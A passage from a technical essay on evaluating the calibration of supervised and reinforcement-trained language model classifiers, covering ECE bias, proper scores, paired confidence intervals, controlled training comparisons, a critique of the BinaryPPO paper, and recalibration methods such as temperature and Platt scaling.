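The size of an ECE is also hard to interpret. The squared gaps in the reliability term are part of the Brier score, so one can calculate that miscalibration makes up 13% of B's total. ECE uses absolute gaps, which do not form part of any proper score in this way, so no such share exists. One of Ferrer and Ramos's datasets shows how misleading ECE can be. A speech system had to decide whether two recordings came from the same person, and 98% of the pairs belonged to one class. Its ECE was 8.6%, or 1.8% in the version that uses only the chosen label, but its normalised log loss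 was 1.97, which recalibration reduced to 0.008.

If a developer wants to know whether a model needs recalibrating, Ferrer and Ramos recommend calibration loss:

$$\text{calibration loss}=\bar S_{\text{raw}}-\bar S_{\text{recalibrated}},$$

where $\bar S$ is the average of a proper score. Dividing by $\bar S_{\text{raw}}$ gives the share of the total loss that recalibration removes, which was more than 99% for the speech system. The result depends on the recalibration method, and a poor one will make the model look better calibrated than it is.

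Estienne and colleagues, who include Ferrer, follow this advice and use log loss as their main score for probabilities. On movie reviews, recalibrating the prompted LLaMA model with 512 examples made it almost perfectly calibrated, but its normalised log loss was still 0.78. A fine-tuned version was less well calibrated but had a lower loss, 0.43. They also re-examine *Just Ask for Calibration*, the 2023 study that favoured stated confidence. On its trivia dataset, the study's proposed methods had the best ECE, but the baseline probabilities had the best Brier score. They explain that the proposed methods made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

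The case for ECE is that it is easier to interpret than log loss. Błasiok and Nakkiran, who criticise the binned version, think it remains popular partly because readers can see it on a reliability diagram as the average distance from the diagonal. Individual bins are also meaningful. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that if the top bin has an error of 0.25, the model is right only about 70% of the time when it is about 95% sure. A developer cannot tell from a log loss of 0.699 whether the model is overconfident, or at which confidence levels.

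This is a good argument for the diagram and the gaps in its bins, but a weaker one for ECE as a single number. ECE averages the gaps, so it loses each gap's sign and position on the scale, which make the diagram useful.

Ferrer and Ramos have the stronger case on choosing which model to deploy. They also claim that measuring calibration has no practical role if nobody can change the system. But someone using a fixed commercial classifier would surely benefit from knowing that its predictions at 0.99 are correct only 85% of the time. Ferrer and Ramos could fairly reply that this user is recalibrating the model by hand, but doing that requires the calibration measurement.

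Their argument is also weaker when the aim is to learn how a training method affects calibration. Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy and distort probabilities at the same time, and a proper score combines both effects in one number. Separating them requires a calibration measure, reported alongside accuracy so that readers don't mistake a lower error rate for more informative confidence.

### Which scores to report

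A short list covers most needs:

| Score | A | B | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 85% | Wrong labels | Everything about the probabilities except which label is highest |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0 | +0.14 | Overall over- or underconfidence | Errors that cancel |
| Brier score | 0.131 | 0.147 | Miscalibration and lack of information together | Differences between extreme probabilities |
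| Log loss | 0.414 | 0.699 | The same, with heavy penalties for confident errors | The cause of a bad score |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.73 | 0.50 | Whether confidence helps to find errors | Miscalibration |

Log loss is the best main score when the probabilities will be used for decisions in which some errors are much worse than others. The Brier score is better for stated confidence, where values of exactly 0 or 100% are common. Reporting both takes no extra data, and a large disagreement between them usually points to a few confident errors. With more than two labels, both scores should use the probabilities of all the labels.

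A reliability diagram with a histogram should accompany the table, because none of these scores shows where on the scale the errors lie. ECE, with the number and type of bins, is still worth including for comparison with earlier papers. With few test items, sampling error can make even a calibrated model's ECE look large, so ECE also needs an error range.

If a person will review uncertain cases, accuracy after handover is more useful than AUROC, provided that the evaluator matches the share of cases handed over to the reviewers' capacity. If reviewers can handle 100 messages, for instance, A would be right on 84.4% of the rest and B on 85%, so A's better AUROC would not yet make it more accurate than B.

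## Setting up a fair comparison

A better Brier score shows that one model's probabilities fit a test set better than another's, but not that the training method caused the difference. An "SFT model" and an "RL model" often also differ in their prompts, how long they trained, and whether they write a reasoning trace.

To show that a training method causes a difference in calibration, a comparison has to keep everything except the method the same. A company choosing between two finished moderation models doesn't need this control, because it only needs to know which one works better on its own messages. It can run each model with whatever prompt and readout suits that model.

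### The protocol

1. State the question before training, including the main score and the smallest difference that would matter. For example: starting from this model and these 2,000 labelled messages, does a 0/1 reward give a Brier score at least 0.02 worse than SFT?
2. Start both runs from the same version of the same model, and let both methods change the same parameters.
3. Give both methods the same labelled examples in the same mix, and spend the same effort on tuning each.
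4. Fix the label set, the prompt and the readout.
5. Set the test items aside before training and remove near-duplicates from the training data. Use a separate validation set to choose learning rates and stopping points.
6. Score both models on the same test items and keep the score for every item.
7. Report the average of the item-by-item differences, with an interval.

Training length is the hardest to match. One epoch of SFT and one epoch of GRPO use very different amounts of compute, and a 0/1 reward keeps pushing label probabilities towards 0 and 1 throughout training. A developer who stops at the best validation accuracy may therefore pick a later, more overconfident checkpoint than one who stops at the best validation log loss. Both methods should use the same stopping rule, and a plot of calibration over the whole run shows how much calibration depends on when training stops.

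### Varying the method and the reasoning separately

Reinforcement-trained models usually reason before they give a label, and supervised classifiers usually don't. Training four models from the same start separates the two influences. Suppose they have these values of average confidence minus accuracy (the numbers are invented):

| Training | No trace | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.04 | 0.12 |
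| RL | 0.10 | 0.14 |

In the full table, RL adds 0.06 without a trace and 0.02 with one. These separate figures are more informative than their average of 0.04 because the effect of RL depends on whether there is a trace. The trace adds 0.06 on average. Someone who trained only the SFT model without a trace and the RL model with one would find a difference of 0.10 and might mistakenly attribute all of it to RL.

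Yaldiz and colleagues trained models only with SFT without reasoning traces and GRPO with them, because their datasets contain no reference reasoning for SFT. They attribute GRPO's higher accuracy to the traces, but the traces could equally explain some of its overconfidence.

The two missing combinations, RL without a trace and SFT with a trace, are both feasible. For RL without a trace, the developer prompts the model to output only a label token and keeps the reward the same. For SFT with a trace, the developer can sample traces from the starting model and train on those that end in the correct label, but messages that the model never labels correctly then drop out of the training set. Using traces from a stronger model avoids this problem but brings in outside knowledge, which could improve the SFT model for reasons unrelated to the training method.

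The two reasoning models need the same readout and the same number of traces. The result also depends on whether the evaluator averages the probabilities or the scores. In the earlier example, seven traces gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.99 and three gave it 0.01. If the message is unsafe, the averaged probability of 0.696 has a squared error of 0.09, which is the error of a system that runs ten traces per message. Averaging the squared errors of the ten separate traces instead gives 0.29, which is the expected error of a system that runs a single trace.

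### Controls

Measuring the starting model's calibration shows whether a training method damaged calibration or failed to improve it. For example, if the starting model is overconfident by 0.15, the SFT model by 0.04 and the RL model by 0.14, SFT has improved calibration and RL has left it almost unchanged. The starting model should answer the same prompts as the trained models, both with and without a reasoning trace.

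This distinction limits what the results of Yaldiz and colleagues can show, because their starting models were already extremely overconfident. They expect a 0/1 reward to harm the calibration of a well-calibrated model too, as the derivation for a single label implies, but they leave that experiment to future work.

Many released models have already had some reinforcement learning, and both the reinforcement-trained and supervised versions built from such a model inherit its effects. If the developer has also published the purely pretrained model, the evaluator should measure it too, and ideally train both versions from it. Pretrained models often ignore instructions, so the prompt may need a few worked examples, which every other model should then also receive. The evaluator can check whether the examples worked by adding up the probability the pretrained model gives to the allowed labels.

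A null test can also check the procedure itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes one that compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. For a training comparison, the equivalent is to compare two SFT runs that differ only in their random seed. If the analysis regularly finds a "significant" difference between such runs, its intervals are too narrow to support claims about SFT and RL.

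### What else can pass for a training effect

A difference in class balance is easy to overlook. If one training script samples safe and unsafe messages equally and the other uses the natural mix, the models learn different base rates. As shown earlier, that difference alone can turn a correct probability of 0.21 into 0.7.

Wrong test labels make confident models look worse. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-label test set are flipped at random. A model that is actually right 99% of the time at a confidence of 0.99 will appear right 94.1% of the time, so it seems overconfident by 0.049. At a confidence of 0.7, the same noise creates a gap of only 0.02. If the training labels have the same errors, SFT also learns to allow for them, so part of its advantage would come from predicting the annotators' mistakes. Having several people relabel a sample of the test items gives an estimate of the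 error rate. For messages on which reasonable people disagree, the share of annotators who chose each label is a better target than a single label.

Training on test items hides overconfidence. Model B always has a confidence of 0.99 and is right on 85% of new messages. If 40% of the test messages had also been in its training data and it classified all of those correctly, its measured accuracy would be 91%, and its measured overconfidence would fall from 0.14 to 0.08.

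Using the test set to choose a checkpoint, as Yaldiz and colleagues did for both methods, is a milder form of the same problem. They trained for 5 epochs with SFT and 20 with GRPO. If they saved one checkpoint per epoch and the checkpoints' chance errors were independent, picking the best of 20 instead of 5 would raise measured accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points on their 1,180 moderation messages. Checkpoints from one run make similar errors, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

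An undertrained baseline can make any new method look good. A quick check is whether the SFT model fits its training examples. If it doesn't, the learning rate, the data format or the scoring script is probably at fault. Too much training also distorts the comparison, because an SFT model that has memorised its examples becomes overconfident on new ones.

Prompts should differ only in the sentence that allows or forbids reasoning. Repeating the test with several wordings shows whether the result depends on a particular one.

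### BinaryPPO

Pandey and Jin (2026), in *BinaryPPO*, report large gains over SFT from a variant of PPO for two-label tasks that learns from a fixed dataset. They also describe its confidence as calibrated. On movie reviews from IMDB, labelled positive or negative, Qwen2.5-3B had these accuracies:

| Training | Accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|
| None | 54.97% |
| SFT, 10 epochs | 55.15% |
| SFT, 20 epochs | 55.38% |
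| Ordinary PPO | 51.14% |
| BinaryPPO, first schedule | 98.26% |
| BinaryPPO, second schedule | 80.33% |

Twenty epochs of SFT improved the starting model by less than half a percentage point on IMDB. Simple word-count classifiers reach well over 80% accuracy on this dataset, so the supervised baseline had evidently not learned the task. Pandey and Jin attribute weak SFT results to noisy labels, class imbalance and sparse supervision, but none of these explanations applies to IMDB, which has thousands of clear examples and equal numbers of both labels.

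The method also adds a supervised term, the log-probability of the true label, to its reinforcement learning objective. Comparing it with SFT therefore cannot isolate the effect of the reward. Oddly, the baseline learned almost nothing from a similar supervised objective.

A more serious problem is that, on two datasets, the models appear to have been tested on items from their own training set. Pandey and Jin say they used the standard training and test splits unless otherwise noted, but Yaldiz and colleagues point out that one of the eight datasets, OpenAI's moderation set, has only a test split. Every accuracy reported on that set corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,680, its full size. Likewise, all the accuracies for JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts, are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be if the test used all 200. A test on 40 held-out prompts would give multiples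 of 2.5%. There would be no overlap if Pandey and Jin used cross-validation or trained on other data, but they describe neither for these results.

Results on new data fit this explanation. When Pandey and Jin trained Qwen on one of these two datasets and tested it on the other, its accuracy was 55.42% on the moderation set and 58.50% on JailbreakBench, down from at least 98%. It scored exactly 50% on newly generated questions from a causal reasoning benchmark, although Gemma-2-2B, the other model they trained, still reached 87.46%. Overlap would also make the baseline look worse, because after 20 epochs of SFT Qwen scored 47.5% on 200 prompts it had probably seen in training.

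One of their ablations may reflect a programming error. Without the term that rewards varied answers, Qwen's accuracy on IMDB was 7.74%, whereas guessing between its two balanced labels would give about 50%. Either the model learned to tell the labels apart but swapped them, or it gave answers that the script could not read. The printed reward also has a sign problem. It multiplies the chosen label's log probability, which is negative, by a positive factor for correct labels and a negative one for wrong labels, so wrong labels would earn more if the scaling constant is positive.

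Pandey and Jin base their claim of calibration on a plot in which accuracy rises with confidence, which shows only that confidence is informative. If answers at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99 were right 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, accuracy would rise too, but every group would be overconfident by about 0.3. They report AUROC, which cannot detect miscalibration, but no ECE, Brier score or log loss. Even a low ECE would mean little for a model that is right on 98% of its training items. *BinaryPPO* is therefore not good evidence that reinforcement learning beats SFT or that it keeps probabilities calibrated.

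### The ECE that chance produces

Even with a sound design, ECE is above zero for a perfectly calibrated model, because the share of right answers in each bin varies by chance and ECE counts every deviation as an error. In a bin of $n_m$ answers with confidence $c$, the expected gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n_m}} .$$

Suppose a calibrated model gives 500 answers with confidence close to 0.8, divided into ten bins of 50. The standard error of the accuracy in each bin is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 0.057. The expected ECE is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times that, which is 0.045. Most such test sets would give an ECE between 0.024 and 0.066.

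The size of this bias depends on the model. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, conclude that comparing two models by their raw estimates is unjustified. In their extreme example, two calibrated models are evaluated with one bin and one test item. The perfect classifier always gets an estimated error of 0, while the model that always predicts 0.5 always gets an estimated error of 0.5.

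In a comparison of SFT and RL models, the bias tends to raise the measured ECE of the better-calibrated model more. Suppose both models are right 85% of the time, with the SFT model's confidence close to 0.85 and the RL model's close to 0.99. Their true ECEs are 0 and 0.14. With 500 items in ten equal bins, the expected measured ECEs are 0.04 and 0.14. Chance adds almost nothing to the RL model's ECE because the model is clearly overconfident in nearly every bin, so random deviations above and below the true gap cancel. The measured difference is therefore 0.10 instead of 0.14.

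Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern in simulations where they knew the true calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models and smaller with equal-mass bins than with equal-width ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adds that the bias is smaller for models whose average accuracy is near 0 or 1, as the factor $c(1-c)$ implies.

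### Debiased estimators

For squared gaps, there is a simple correction. Let $g_m$ be the gap in bin $m$ and $s_m^2$ the sample variance of outcome minus confidence within that bin. The debiased estimate is

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\left(g_m^2-\frac{s_m^2}{n_m}\right),$$

which subtracts the squared gap that chance alone would be expected to produce. This is equivalent to the estimator of Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, who write it as a sum over pairs of answers. If 43 of 50 answers at 0.8 are right, the squared gap is 0.0036 and the correction is 0.0025, which leaves 0.0011. If 42 are right, the result is −0.0011. Lane notes that debiased estimates can be slightly negative. They should stay negative in any average over datasets or runs, because rounding them up to zero brings back the bias.

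Ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, has no exact correction of this kind. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes what it describes as a heuristic, which adds simulated random noise to each bin's observed accuracy, measures how much this raises the ECE on average, and subtracts that amount. For the calibrated model at 0.8, the correction lowers the expected ECE from 0.045 to about 0.026, so it removes less than half of the bias.

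Roelofs and colleagues suggest another estimator, which uses the largest number of equal-mass bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. In their tests, it worked better than the debiased estimator for miscalibrated models but worse for calibrated ones. A study of SFT and RL is likely to include both kinds of model, so researchers should choose one estimator in advance and use it for every model.

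A more direct way to judge a single ECE is to compare it with the errors a calibrated model would get by chance. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a test that keeps the model's probabilities, repeatedly draws new labels at random from them, and recalculates the error each time. In their example, only 1.6% of the simulated errors exceed the real one, so a calibrated model would be unlikely to produce an error that large. The test does not show which of two models is better calibrated, because its result also depends on the number of items. With enough items, it will reject a model whose error is real but tiny, while a much worse model can pass on a small test set.

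### Intervals for the difference

For scores that are averages over items, such as the Brier score and log loss, the calculation is short. Let $d_i$ be the RL model's score on item $i$ minus the SFT model's score. The standard error of the average difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}},$$

and the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired version because models tend to find the same questions hard, and taking differences removes that shared variation.

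The paired bootstrap serves the same purpose for scores that are not simple averages. The evaluator draws $n$ items at random with replacement, calculates both models' scores on that draw, and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. The evaluator must draw related items, such as paraphrases or messages from one conversation, as a group. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error.

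The bootstrap is unreliable for ECE when a model is close to calibrated, because resampling adds more chance variation to that already in the test set. The calibrated model at 0.8 has an average ECE of 0.045 on real test sets and about 0.064 on bootstrap copies of them, so the interval tends to miss the true value of 0. Sun and colleagues confirmed this kind of failure in simulations and derived an interval for the squared error that includes zero when the estimate is small enough to be due to chance. For the root of the squared error of a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval was 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests miscalibration, but their interval was 0 to 8.27%.

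For the main comparison, the difference in Brier score or log loss is safer than the difference in ECE. Brier score, log loss, and average confidence minus accuracy are all averages over items, so the difference between the models on any of them has an ordinary paired confidence interval.

An interval computed by resampling items applies only to the two trained models and does not show how the result might change if the developer trained them again. Suppose five pairs of runs, each pair sharing a training sample, give Brier differences of 0.031, 0.012, 0.024, −0.004 and 0.017, with an average of 0.016. A bootstrap that resamples the five pairs would give an interval of roughly 0.006 to 0.026, which is too narrow because there are so few runs. The standard t-interval runs from −0.0005 to 0.0325. It includes zero, so five pairs are not quite enough to establish a difference. The bootstrap can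 resample runs and items together when there are many runs. If there is only one run per method, the conclusion should be about those two models and not about SFT and RL in general.

Adding a starting model and a pretrained model to the two-by-two design gives six models and 15 possible pairs. At a 5% threshold, at least one pair is quite likely to look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, adjusts for all the pairs, including those a user might prefer not to report. Naming two or three comparisons in advance loses less power than adjusting for all 15. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to any number of models on the same items.

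### How many items a difference of 0.02 needs

Miller's formula gives the number of items needed to detect a difference $\delta$ with 80% probability at a 5% false-positive rate:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}.$$

Take the two models that are right 85% of the time, with confidences of 0.85 and 0.99. Their Brier scores differ by the square of 0.14, which is almost exactly 0.02. The number of items depends mainly on how often the models choose different labels:

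| Test | Variance of the difference | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same items, identical labels | 0.010 | about 200 |
| Same items, labels differ on 10% | 0.079 | about 1,540 |
| Separate test sets | 0.185 | about 3,630 for each model |

The middle row is the most realistic for two separately trained models. With 500 items and the same disagreement, the test would reliably detect only differences of 0.035 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.02 in accuracy, or in average confidence minus accuracy, takes about 1,960 items.

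Raw ECE needs far more items. With 2,000 items in ten bins, a calibrated model with confidence near 0.8 has an expected ECE of 0.023, which is larger than the difference in question. Reducing that to 0.005 would take about 41,000 items.

If the models reason before answering, some of the variance comes from the random choice of reasoning trace. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging scores over ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Lowering the temperature is not a substitute, because it changes the probabilities under study. Sampling more traces or adding more items does not reduce the variation between training runs.

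### What a report should state

- The question, the main score, the smallest difference that matters, and whether the researchers fixed these before seeing results.
- The exact starting model and what is known of its earlier training.
- The number of training examples, the mix of labels in training and in the test, and how often annotators disagreed.
- The full prompts, the label tokens, the readout, the temperature and the number of traces.
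- The complete training objective for each method, including any supervised term or KL penalty.
- The learning rates tried, the stopping rule and the number of training runs for each method.
- How the researchers separated the test items, and which data they used to choose checkpoints.
- Accuracy and average confidence for every model, including the untouched starting model.
- The paired difference with its interval, the method behind the interval, and the number of items and groups of related items.
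- For ECE, the type and number of bins, and the value that a calibrated model with the same confidences would get by chance.
- A file with each item's true label and each model's label probabilities, so that others can calculate any score the report leaves out.

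## Recalibrating both models and comparing again

A controlled comparison can show that an RL model's probabilities are worse than an SFT model's, but not how hard they would be to fix. If the RL model is overconfident by the same factor on every message, a developer can correct it with about a hundred labelled messages. If it no longer separates doubtful messages from clear ones, no adjustment to its output will help. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator recalibrates both models and scores them again. Recalibration fits a function $g$ that converts each reported probability into a better one, without changing the model. If this closes the gap between the two models' scores, they differed only in scale. A gap that remains whatever correction is used means that the RL model's probabilities contain less information about which messages are doubtful.

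Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, make this exact for any proper scoring rule. They split the expected loss of a model $f$ into two parts:

$$\text{loss}(f)=\underbrace{\text{loss}(f)-\min_g \text{loss}(g\circ f)}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\min_g \text{loss}(g\circ f)}_{\text{refinement error}},$$

where $g\circ f$ means the model's output after the adjustment. The first part is what the calibration loss of Ferrer and Ramos estimates. With a finite number of labels nobody can search over every possible $g$, so the evaluator picks a small family of adjustments.

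### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number $T$. A user who has only probabilities can raise each to the power $1/T$ and renormalise:

$$\hat p_k=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the two calculations give the same result, so the method also works on a hosted classifier whose logits aren't available.

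With two labels, a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a logit gap of $\log(0.99/0.01)=4.6$. Dividing by a temperature of 2.5 reduces the gap to 1.84, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.86. The same temperature lowers a confidence of 0.9999 to 0.98 and one of 0.80 to 0.64.

The evaluator fits $T$ by minimising log loss on labelled messages that the model has not trained on. The loss is convex in $1/T$, so a simple search finds the minimum. Model B from the scoring example has a confidence of 0.99 on every message and is right 85% of the time. Its gap is $\log(0.99/0.01)=4.60$ but should be $\log(0.85/0.15)=1.73$, so the best temperature is $4.60/1.73=2.65$.

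Fitting $T$ takes little data because it is a single parameter. For B, fitting it amounts to measuring accuracy, and with 100 labels the standard error is 0.036. An error of that size adds only about 0.001 to the expected Brier score.

However, fitting $T$ only works if the model gets some of the labelled messages wrong. If it gets all of them right, log loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, and recalibration makes the model more overconfident. A model that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 messages. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T\ge 1$ or adding a little regularisation.

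The idea has been traced to the statistician Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made it popular for neural networks. On an image task with 100 classes, fitting a single temperature cut a classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which fits a separate weight for every pair of classes, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 held-out images.

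### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling adds a second number. If $z$ is the logit of "Unsafe" minus the logit of "Safe", the new probability of "unsafe" is

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}},$$

with $a$ and $b$ chosen to minimise log loss on held-out labels. Temperature scaling is the case $b=0$ and $a=1/T$.

The extra term matters when a model leans towards one label. In the first section's example, a model had a confidence of 0.8 on 200 messages and was right on 70% of its "unsafe" labels and 90% of its "safe" ones. It was right 80% of the time overall, so the best temperature is 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Platt scaling with $a=1.10$ and $b=-0.67$ gives the two groups "unsafe" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, which match the share of messages in each group that were unsafe.

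Unlike temperature scaling, Platt scaling can move a message's probability across 0.5 and change its label, so the evaluator has to measure accuracy again afterwards.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the true frequency does not fall as the score rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the held-out labels, using the same merging procedure that Dimitriadis and colleagues use to choose bins. The height of each step is the observed frequency among the examples merged into it.

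Isotonic regression's flexibility means it needs more data. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) varied the number of held-out cases used for calibration from 32 to 8,192 on eight problems. Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, and isotonic regression was at least as good with 1,000 or more. When models were already well calibrated, both methods made calibration worse if the held-out set was small. The study tested older classifiers, such as boosted trees and support vector machines, but recalibrating a language model's label probability is the same one-dimensional problem.

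With about 1,000 held-out cases, the choice between temperature scaling and isotonic regression may hardly matter. Guo and colleagues used 872 held-out examples to recalibrate a classifier of movie reviews. Its ECE fell from 6.63% to 1.84% with temperature scaling and to 1.65% with isotonic regression. On 1,821 test reviews, the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning can distort probabilities in ways that isotonic regression can correct but temperature scaling can't fully correct. In the derivation for a 0/1 reward, training pushed the probabilities for two groups, one 60% unsafe and one 90% unsafe, to 0.94 and 0.99. Correcting the first group takes a temperature of 6.8, and correcting the second takes 2.1. If the groups are equally large, the best compromise is 2.9, which leaves them at 0.72 and 0.83. Isotonic regression would restore 0.6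 and 0.9. A KL penalty makes the distortion more even. With $\beta=0.1$ and a calibrated starting model, a temperature of 5 brings the groups back to 0.62 and 0.88. A gap that remains after temperature scaling may therefore still be one of scale, and an evaluator with enough labels should try isotonic regression before concluding that the model has lost information.

### Fitting and scoring

The evaluator should recalibrate both models using the same held-out messages and the same family of adjustments, chosen in advance. The messages must be separate from both the training set and the test set. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* explains that a model does better on examples it was trained on, so an adjustment fitted to those examples leaves the probabilities too close to 0 and 1. In a comparison of training methods, this mistake would favour whichever model had memorised less.

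If labeled examples are scarce, the evaluator can divide them into five parts and score each part with an adjustment fitted on the other four. To compute a bootstrap interval for the difference between the models, the evaluator should refit the adjustments in every draw, because the fitted values also vary from sample to sample.

Recalibration also helps with choosing a checkpoint, which is one of the hardest things to match between SFT and RL. Guo and colleagues found that an image classifier's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss got worse. Stopping at the lowest log loss would have sacrificed some of that accuracy to avoid overconfidence that temperature scaling can remove later. Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. In their experiments on images and large tabular datasets, this usually gave a lower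 final test loss, though the results on small datasets were noisier. Using this rule for both SFT and RL would compare each method at the checkpoint where its recalibrated probabilities are most informative.

### Models A and B again

Model A is already calibrated, so recalibration doesn't change it. It lowers model B's confidence from 0.99 to 0.85 on every message. The last row of the table gives the total loss from moderating all 1,000 messages, counting nine units for each missed unsafe message and one for each false alarm. As before, this assumes that each group divides evenly between the two labels.

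| Score | A | B, original | B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| Brier score | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.1275 |
| Log loss | 0.414 | 0.699 | 0.423 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cost of moderation | 400 | 750 | 500 |

The gap in log loss shrinks from 0.285 to 0.009, so 97% of it was scale. On the Brier score, B now beats A.

The two scores rank the models differently because the models have different kinds of information. B picks the right label more often, while A can identify 400 messages on which its label is 95% likely to be right. B is more useful when one kind of error is less than three times as bad as the other, and A is more useful when it is between 3 and 19 times as bad. Suppose missing an unsafe message is nine times as bad as flagging a safe one. The moderator should then flag any message with an "unsafe" probability above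 0.1. Recalibrated B never gives a probability below 0.15, so the moderator has to flag everything. With A, the moderator can pass 200 messages, of which only 10 are unsafe.

Recalibrated B still can't pick out doubtful cases, because its confidence is the same on every message.

### What recalibration cannot repair

With two labels, temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with positive $a$) are strictly increasing, so they do not change the AUROC for unsafe against safe messages. Isotonic regression can change it slightly because it can give messages with neighbouring scores the same value.

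Recalibration can more easily change the AUROC for right against wrong answers. In the example where Platt scaling corrected a lean towards "unsafe", all 200 messages began with a confidence of 0.8, so this AUROC was 0.5. Afterwards, the "unsafe" labels had a confidence of 0.7 and the "safe" labels 0.9, which raised the AUROC to 0.66. The chosen label already indicated which answers were more likely to be right, but the confidence did not reflect this until Platt scaling was applied. With three or more labels, even temperature scaling can change which of two messages has the higher confidence.

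Rounding can destroy information before recalibration. If a script prints four decimals, every logit gap above about 10 becomes a probability of 1.0000. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability becomes exactly 1 at a gap of about 17, and in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, at about 6. Two messages with gaps of 20 and 40 then get the same probability, though a temperature of 10 would have given them 0.88 and 0.98. Scikit-learn adds a tiny constant to each probability before taking its logarithm, which prevents an error message but gives all the rounded values the same logit. The evaluator should save the log-probabilities of both labels, because the less likely label's value still reflects the gap.

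A fit can also fail when the data change. If harder messages arrive and B's accuracy falls to 70%, its confidence stays at 0.85, so B is as overconfident as it was before recalibration.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested this on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all trained on human preferences. In one setting they calibrated the models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions. Temperature scaling lowered ECE for two models but raised it for the other two, from 0.178 to 0.251 for a version of Llama 3.1 and from 0.058 to 0.095 for Vicuna. When they calibrated on the same kind of exam questions as the test, all four models had an ECE below 0.06. The shift from Alpaca to the exams was severe because they differ in format as well as subject.

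### Temperatures for RLHF models

Kadavath and colleagues reported an early recalibration of a reinforcement-trained language model in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. After RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness, calibration looked very poor, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it on three evaluations.

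A single temperature worked on all three, which suggests that RLHF had mostly rescaled the model's confidence and left the underlying information intact. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature could not fix. The warning applies to RLVR without a KL penalty, which distorts calibration less evenly.

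A single temperature improved the calibration of another RLHF model much less. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted temperatures on instruction data and tested Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, a set of exam questions. A single temperature lowered the model's ECE only from 0.298 to 0.270. They argue that few tokens in a long response carry facts, so a temperature fitted to the whole text mostly reflects the tokens that don't.

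Their alternative adds one layer to the network to predict a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal state. It lowered the ECE to 0.125 without changing accuracy. On trivia questions, it reduced Llama's ECE from 0.221 to 0.069, but Qwen-7b-Chat's only from 0.272 to 0.254.

Much of the gain came from an unusual loss function, which is ordinary log loss when the model's top token is correct but pushes the probabilities towards equality over the whole vocabulary when that token is wrong. With ordinary log loss throughout, the adaptive layer's ECE on MMLU was still 0.226. Raising the weight on the push towards equality from 0.5 to 0.6 helped on MMLU but hurt on trivia questions, so the weight partly controls overall confidence, and setting it well requires labels from the intended task.

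*Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives a later reason for caution, from a task in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Perfectly chosen temperatures for each token would help a good deal, but layers trained to predict those temperatures did no better than one global temperature.

### Fine-tuning to restore calibration

Other methods change the model's weights. They can fix a model for practical use, but they don't help separate differences in scale from differences in information when comparing models, because the extra training may also add information.

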